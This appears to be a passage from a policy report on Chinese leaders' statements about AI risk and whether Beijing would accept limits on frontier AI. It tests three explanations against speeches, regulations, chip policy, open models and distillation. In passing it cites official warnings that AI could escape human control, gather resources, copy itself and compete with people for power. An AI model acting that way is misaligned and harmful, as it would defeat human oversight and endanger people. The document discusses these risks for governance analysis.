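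Li called for "improving AI governance" in the 2026 work report, the first to use such language. He also urged faster adoption of AI agents and promised support for open-source models. Warnings and promotion are therefore both increasing, but promotion started from a much higher level.

Other officials were more specific that month. In its report, the state planning agency called for faster work on a system to prevent and control AI safety risks, while its head, Zheng Shanjie, cited a projection that AI-related industries would produce more than 10 trillion yuan a year by 2030. Li Lecheng, the industry minister, told reporters that AI must "remain under the control of people". His ministry mainly promotes industry, so diplomats are not the only officials who call for human control.

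Qi Xiangdong, the chairman of a cybersecurity company and a delegate to the government's advisory body, warned that AI with "superhuman" abilities could escape human control. He proposed using more AI in cyber defence to counter this.

### Before and after the July keynote

The cabinet's main messages on AI changed little after Xi's warning in Shanghai. On 29 June 2026, less than three weeks before the warning, Li Qiang chaired a State Council meeting, which Xinhua's *Chinese premier chairs State Council executive meeting* (2026) summarises. The cabinet called for faster construction of very large computing clusters, for which the Five-Year Plan in March had promised only feasibility studies. It also told officials to uphold the "bottom line of AI security". In the fuller Chinese account, *国务院：深入实施"人工智能+"行动* (2026) ("State Council: Implement 'AI Plus' in Depth"), this includes rules for testing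 and certification, and supervision that varies with the level of risk. The cabinet also wanted to support companies in "frontier exploration" (前沿探索).

Li chaired another meeting on AI Plus on 16 October, three months after the keynote. In Xinhua's English report, three of the four paragraphs of instructions on AI concern practical uses, computing power, electricity and data. The fourth, which contains 22 of the 136 words of instructions, calls for stronger risk assessment and different measures for different industries. The phrase "loss of control" does not appear in the English report or the Chinese one.

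A week earlier, the Party and the government had jointly issued opinions on "new quality productive forces", the official term for growth led by technology. *再提"人工智能+"！* (2026) ("'AI Plus' Again!"), a National Business Daily article, quotes the passage on AI. The passage begins with AI in traditional industries, cars, phones and robots, and ends with the same three systems for monitoring, warning and emergency response. Xi's phrase has thus gone almost unchanged from the Politburo to the cabinet, the Five-Year Plan, a speech to foreigners and back into a domestic policy document. It is standing policy, so he did not devise it for the audience in Shanghai.

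The newspaper also interviewed Pan Helin, an economist on an expert committee of the industry ministry. Pan argued that China should put practical uses first and avoid a single-minded race to build models with ever more parameters (their adjustable numbers). His reason was commercial, though the approach would also suit someone who wanted slower progress at the frontier. He said that China's strengths are its factories and engineers, and that it should spend its limited resources where they bring quick returns. He wanted compulsory safety tests before launch in fields such as medicine and finance, and lighter rules for office software and entertainment.

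Two days after Xi's speech, the Party journal Qiushi explained it to domestic readers in a commentary on its website, *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026) ("Let the Steed of AI Run Both Fast and Steadily"). The writer says that AI development would stagnate without speed and be reckless without stability. The commentary lists biased algorithms, people seeing only one point of view online, and misuse of data as dangers, but does not mention AI escaping control.

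Chen Bailiang and Li Minrong (2026) did mention that danger in August, in a People's Daily article with almost the same title. They wrote that harm from out-of-control technology could instantly wipe out the benefits of speed. But they also described AI as a winner-takes-all contest in which a country that is one step slow may lose the initiative, and they wanted China to seize the high ground at the frontier.

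The day before, People's Daily had opened another article on AI (2026) by quoting Xi's April 2025 remarks to the Politburo about self-reliance and practical use, rather than the Shanghai keynote, given only a month before the article. By 1 December the paper's emphasis had shifted slightly. A theory article (2026) called safety and control an increasingly important precondition (重要前提) for developing AI well. "Precondition" is stronger than "balance", but a newspaper article cannot require companies to meet that condition before they proceed.

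### What the binding rules restrict

China regulates AI products more tightly than most countries do. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow the Interim Measures. If their service could sway public opinion, they must pass a security assessment and register the algorithm. These rules are very close to the invented example of step 3 on the scale of restraint.

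The measures exempt organisations that develop or use AI without offering it to the public in China, so a company can train a model of any size in its own laboratory without registering it under these rules. The measures regulate training only by requiring developers to use lawful data, respect intellectual property and obtain consent for personal information. These requirements do not limit how capable a model becomes. The accompanying technical standard also mainly concerns what a model tells people. A model must refuse at least 95% of a test set of questions it should not answer, and the standard's list of risks begins with content that violates "core socialist values".

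Other rules with the same focus took effect in September 2025. They require companies to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video, both visibly and in the file's metadata.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, includes an article on AI. Under it, the state supports research on algorithms and the construction of computing infrastructure, and undertakes to improve ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. The legislature has thus written both development and security into law without specifying which takes priority when they conflict. Concordia AI expects more AI provisions in existing laws and sees no sign that a comprehensive AI law is imminent.

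In February 2025 the government revised its national emergency plan and named AI safety among the risks officials must prepare for. The preparations still seemed incomplete in March 2026, when Miao Wei, a former industry minister, proposed an emergency system for AI involving several departments and regular drills.

The most direct Chinese treatment of loss of control is in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 published in September 2025. The framework adds a principle on preventing loss of control and warns that AI could threaten humanity's survival. It considers systems that gather resources, copy themselves and compete with people for power, and recommends ways for humans to intervene and shut a system down. This is more explicit than anything Xi, Li or Ding has told foreigners, but the framework is guidance and is not legally binding.

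None of the binding rules described here limits the computing power used in training or requires a developer to stop when a model reaches a specified ability. The rules may still slow companies down, because testing takes time and a company that cannot release a model earns less money to train the next one. Trivium China saw a willingness to slow releases in 2026. Regulators could also extend the existing registration system from public products to laboratory models more easily than a government without such a system could create one.

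### What changes with the audience

The leadership uses much of the same vocabulary in both places. The table shows where some of the main phrases appear.

| Phrase or idea | At home | In Xi's Shanghai keynote |
|---|---|---|
| "Unprecedented risks" | Xi to the Politburo, April 2025 | No |
| Monitoring, early warning and emergency response | Xi to the Politburo, AI Plus, the Five-Year Plan, the October 2026 opinions | Yes |
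| Human control of AI | Industry minister, March 2026; Framework 2.0 | Yes |
| Preventing loss of control of AI | Framework 2.0; People's Daily, August 2026 | Yes |
| Winning superiority in AI | Xi to the Politburo | No |

China's leaders warn about AI at home as well as abroad, and they also promote it to foreign audiences. In June 2026 Li told an international business audience in Dalian that China's AI sector had seen "explosive growth" (Xinhua, *China's AI sector sees "explosive growth"*, 2026). Xi promoted AI at APEC that November without warning about it.

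Xi presents AI abroad as a public good that every country should share, but at home as a contest that China must win, with safety as one of the things that will sustain rapid development. Safety at home also includes protecting the Party. In November 2025 the Politburo held a session on governing the internet, and in an introduction to Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session* (2025), CSET observed that Xi seemed to regard AI as more of a help than a threat to the Party's control of the internet. That view would give him a security reason to want more AI.

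The contrast also appears in the targets of the March 2026 Five-Year Plan. The plan has 20 headline indicators, eight of them binding. One binding target is a 17% cut in carbon dioxide emissions per unit of GDP, which officials can measure and must answer for. The plan sets no comparable limit on AI. The indicators closest to AI are the digital economy's share of GDP and growth in research spending, and both are targets to reach or exceed.

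## Three explanations of the speeches, tested against the cases

China's leaders have warned about AI risk but have never publicly offered to slow AI development. Some analysts think the leaders are worried and would accept limits if the United States did too. Others think the speeches are diplomacy, meant to win over developing countries, weaken US export controls and make Washington look reckless. A third possibility is managed growth, in which the leaders believe that control makes growth last and can say so to any audience without implying that growth should slow.

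A government can have more than one of these motives. Worry and managed growth overlap most, since leaders could take the dangers seriously under either. The two differ in what leaders would give up to reduce those dangers.

### Who holds each view

MIRI makes the boldest case that the speeches reflect worry. In its April 2026 memo, it cites the leaders' speeches, the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons and the work of China's standards committee to argue that Beijing has consistently signalled its willingness to coordinate. There is also evidence of worry outside the speeches. In May 2026 Scott Singer, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, noted that Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the results were similar to his company's. According to a column in Jewish World Review, Concordia AI found that China's monthly output of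 papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026.

Some Chinese foreign policy scholars use equally strong language. Xiao (2026), in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, writes that China and the United States share a responsibility not to contribute jointly to "systemic, or even existential, risk". Sun Chenghao, who like Xiao works at Tsinghua University, focuses more on diplomacy. Sun (2026), in *AI Competition and Consensus*, sees important common interests between the two countries despite their disputes over technology, and discusses building their agreements into multilateral frameworks.

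All this shows that Chinese experts are worried, but not that the leaders would accept a limit, because a researcher's paper doesn't bind the Politburo.

Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, is the strongest sceptic. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he argues that Beijing sees safety talks as a way to get technology it needs to catch up. His best evidence is the May 2024 talks in Geneva where, by his account, the Americans sent technical experts who described the greatest shared risks, and the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about export controls on chips. Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, calls the same meeting "a cautious but meaningful step". They could both be right, since diplomats can complain about chips and still find the talks useful. McGuire knows the talks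 well from his old job, but it also gives him a stake in the export controls he defends.

McGuire also expects Beijing to treat any limit on AI as arms control. He writes that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages. He adds that China never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis, which pushed Washington and Moscow into their first agreements.

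The case for managed growth comes mainly from people who study Chinese domestic policy. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) describe control and growth as competing aims, and say the balance between them shifts with China's view of its own technological and economic strength. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, found that safety was becoming a higher priority for Beijing but was still tied to competition and technological progress. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that matches people at most tasks. An expert in DigiChina's forum on the April 2025 Politburo session likewise thought China expected to win through adoption.

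If Chan is right, China's leaders want the most advanced models less than they want useful AI throughout the country's factories. Managed growth therefore gives China little reason to suggest a limit on those models, but it doesn't imply that China would refuse one.

### What each view predicts

| View | Audience | Wording | Reply to a direct offer | Costs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worry | Warnings at home and abroad, including in private | Specific dangers and thresholds | Questions about the terms, or a counter-offer | Delay, inspections, lost sales |
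| Diplomacy | Mainly foreigners, above all developing countries | Fairness, monopoly, American misconduct | Warm words, or a demand for chips | Training places, conferences |
| Managed growth | The same message for everyone | Safety paired with development | The usual formula, with no yes or no | Rules on products at home |

Many of the speeches only offer to talk, which fits all three explanations, so they do little to help outsiders choose between them.

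### The cases side by side

The table gives each case its grade on the five-step scale and the view it fits best.

| Case | Step | Best fit |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang Jun at the Security Council, July 2023 | 1 | Worry |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 2 | Worry |
| Rules on public chatbots, since August 2023 | 3 | Managed growth |
| Li Qiang in Shanghai, July 2024 | 1 | Managed growth |
| Xi and Biden on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Just short of 4 | Worry |
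| Ding Xuexiang at Davos, January 2025 | 2 | Managed growth |
| Li in Shanghai, July 2025 | 2 | Diplomacy |
| Ma Zhaoxu at the Security Council, September 2025 | 1 | Diplomacy |
| Xi's Shanghai keynote, July 2026 | 2 | Managed growth |
| Guo Jiakun on the slowdown, September 2026 | Below 1 | Diplomacy |
| Xi and Trump in Washington, September 2026 | 2 | Any of the three |
| Xi and Trump in Shenzhen, November 2026 | 2, or 4 if China confirms the military pledge | Worry |
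| Mao Ning on a pause, December 2026 | 2 | Managed growth |

Some of the warnings were addressed to domestic audiences, which counts against a purely diplomatic explanation. Xi warned the Politburo of unprecedented risks in April 2025. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the Party journal Qiushi went much further in mid-November 2026, warning that an "intelligence explosion" might produce AI whose aims clash with what people wanted from it, and that humanity might not survive this. Matt Sheehan, quoted there, calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Qiushi is written for Party members, so it is an unlikely place to try to impress foreign governments. But the Qiushi article doesn't call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view.

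Diplomacy does explain which warnings foreign audiences hear. Li and Xi both left AI's dangers out of speeches about development and trade, and China's UN delegates complained about exclusive clubs more consistently than they warned about losing control of AI.

Managed growth best explains the officials' wording. Xi describes a steed that is fast and steady, Ding says a car needs brakes so that the driver can accelerate, and the cabinet's plans put a paragraph on safety after pages on adoption. Leaders who were worried about AI might speak that way too, but they would also have reason to say at what point a model becomes too dangerous to build, and no senior official has done so in public.

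### The offer nobody has made

China's reply to a direct offer would be the most useful test, but no US government has publicly made one so far. Sam Altman told Fortune that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety, but *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports that both had rejected a slowdown before they met in Washington. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* urged the two governments to discuss a slowdown that month, but the published results of the meeting don't mention one. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026) recounts that Trump wrote that China shared his wish to leave AI alone, but this is Trump's account of China's view.

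Dario Amodei's proposal for a slowdown was a poor substitute for a government's offer, because he runs a company and also wanted tighter chip controls. Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, argue that if somebody combines a policy proposal with an attack on the Chinese Communist Party, the Party will answer the attack. Beyond the official reaction, they found more scepticism than rejection. Some influential people in China's AI policy community told Sheehan and Zhuang that they were interested in slowing frontier AI development as one response to its risks.

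Other advisers put development first. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "Development is paramount" and opposed restrictions that would hinder AI "simply because of one concern or another" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). Gao was not speaking for the government, but he said this six days before Mao avoided the same question. His view is what we would expect from an adviser if the managed growth explanation is correct.

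It is hard to imagine an American proposal that Chinese state media would welcome. The Global Times article *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes experts who think Americans on both sides of the debate over slowing AI aim to contain China. Yet two days earlier, the same newspaper published *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), in which experts say that no winner of the race could escape AI's risks. The newspaper accepts that the danger is shared but distrusts any American proposal for addressing it.

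Two exchanges between China and the Biden administration come closest to testing these explanations, but they support opposite conclusions. If McGuire's account is right, the Americans brought up the risks of AI in Geneva while the Chinese talked about chips. In Lima six months later, Xi agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. McGuire calls that step sensible but thinks nuclear weapons are probably "a class of one", because neither country would give up the advantages of AI anywhere else in its armed forces. If China confirmed the pledge that Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting, McGuire would be at least partly wrong.

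The burdens China has accepted so far fit managed growth and diplomacy better than worry. Registration rules take up its companies' time, and WAICO costs the government money. The Carnegie Endowment found in 2025 that China's AI safety association mostly represented China abroad and advised the government. The association did not appear to have the structure to test frontier models independently, as its British and American counterparts do. Testing dangerous models could have been a sign of worry.

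### Chips and computing power

China is trying hard to make its own AI chips and build larger computing clusters, which looks like the opposite of restraint. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese labs still want more high-end chips but have adapted to the shortage, which is now "a managed condition rather than a crisis". Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD can link up to 8,192 Huawei processors into one system, which helps make up for weaker individual chips.

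Outsiders can infer little from China's push to make its own chips about whether it would accept a limit on its most powerful models. Any government that depended on a rival for chips would want its own, whether or not it meant to accept such a limit. It would also need chips to run existing models in factories and hospitals, and AI Plus calls for a great deal of that. American policy gives Beijing another reason to continue, because Chinese companies can't plan data centres around such an uncertain supply of chips. Researchers at Fudan University describe Washington's approach to chip sales as "selective, conditional approval" and see no broader softening behind it. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes a US choice between making deals with China and enforcing its controls more strictly.

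Outsiders would learn more from the chip drive if China also offered to account for its chips, but none of the speeches contains such an offer. CSET lists such accounting among the costly signals a government could send, and it would help inspectors check a limit on training.

### Open-weight models

Many Chinese companies publish the weights of their models, the learned numbers that make a model work, so anyone can download, run and modify the models. Xi endorsed open source in his keynote, and Kendra Schaefer told DigiChina that this was notable because of recent speculation that Chinese companies would be unable to continue releasing open models.

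The releases are fairly strong evidence that Beijing does not consider the current models very dangerous. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* cites an evaluation in which Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did. If China's government were very worried about such misuse, it could order companies to hold models back until they passed a test, since it has more power over its companies than most governments do. It might still worry about future systems that could escape control, so the releases are weaker evidence about whether it would cap those.

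Open models also serve Chinese diplomacy, since a developing country can use them without paying an American company or asking anyone's permission. Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?*, writes that China responded to the American debate by offering openness instead of restraint, and counts both open models and WAICO as part of that response.

If China stopped releasing its best models, it might be acting out of caution, or it might want to keep a valuable technology from foreign competitors, the motive Chinese officials attribute to American export controls. To tell which, outsiders would need to see whether Chinese companies also stopped training stronger models for their own use.

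### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. McGuire says that "distillation attacks" illicitly copy the abilities of American models and that, like chip smuggling, they are part of a campaign to steal American technology. Three US security agencies made the same charge in September 2026.

Mao publicly called the charges groundless. In talks that July, Reuters reported in November, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. Developers everywhere use it, often on their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing products. This defence therefore addresses the charge that distillation is improper in itself, but not the charge that the companies broke the terms they had agreed to.

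The accusations are weak evidence about limits because a company that is behind has a commercial reason to copy the leader, whatever its government thinks about safety. They matter more for trust, because if Washington believes Chinese companies evade its rules, it will demand stricter inspections in any deal, which makes the deal harder for Beijing to accept.

Distillation could also make a joint slowdown easier to maintain. A company that learns from American models has less to learn when those models stop improving. How much this would slow China depends on how much its companies rely on distillation, which is disputed. One US official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

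### Can the country in second place go first?

A good objection to drawing conclusions from China's silence about a pause is that a country that is behind has more to lose from stopping, because a pause would fix its rival's lead in place. McGuire puts the gap at eight months. Du (2026) reports in *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* that Chinese AI executives warned in January 2026 that the gap was wide and might grow. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expect China to reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. In The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia calls AI a "core sovereignty capability" for Beijing and thinks China would not be receptive to a pause shaped by American companies.

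A follower may also expect the leader to meet the dangers first. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, interviewed for Thompson's *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), says Chinese labs think they can "piggyback" on American work on alignment and security. In Leicht and Singer's *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026), Singer says Beijing's hostile reaction in September probably reflected geopolitics, and its position may shift once Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

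The objection explains why China has not offered to stop first, but not why it hasn't said what would persuade it to stop. Beijing could say that it would accept a cap on new models once the gap had closed to a certain size, or if inspectors had equal access in both countries. Saying so would not slow any Chinese company until the United States met the terms.

Some terms would even favour the weaker side. McGuire estimates that China will produce about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. If both countries capped the computing power used to train a model at a level above what Chinese companies could reach, American companies would hit the cap first and China could catch up. China has not proposed this in public either. Its leaders may expect to need more computing power than such a cap would allow, or may not want to endorse government rationing of chips.

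Chinese officials may also have concluded that Washington would refuse to ease chip controls, the condition they care about most. Singer wrote in May that the United States should refuse, as it did in 2024, to ease the controls in return for Chinese promises on safety. Sheehan (2026) also opposes the trade in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, because he thinks safety work done as a half-hearted concession would fail. He expects each country to act on safety out of self-interest and treats a binding agreement as a bonus. If even American experts who favour talks with China rule out this bargain, Beijing has less reason to propose it. China's constant complaints about export controls could be read as an unofficial condition for a deal, though no official has said what China would limit if the controls were lifted.

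China has made a conditional promise before, when it was behind in nuclear testing. In October 1993, having carried out far fewer tests than the United States, it announced that it would stop testing once a comprehensive ban took effect. It kept testing until July 1996, then declared a moratorium and signed the test ban treaty that September. A leadership that wanted to limit AI but feared being left behind could make the same kind of promise, and could even insist on catching up first.
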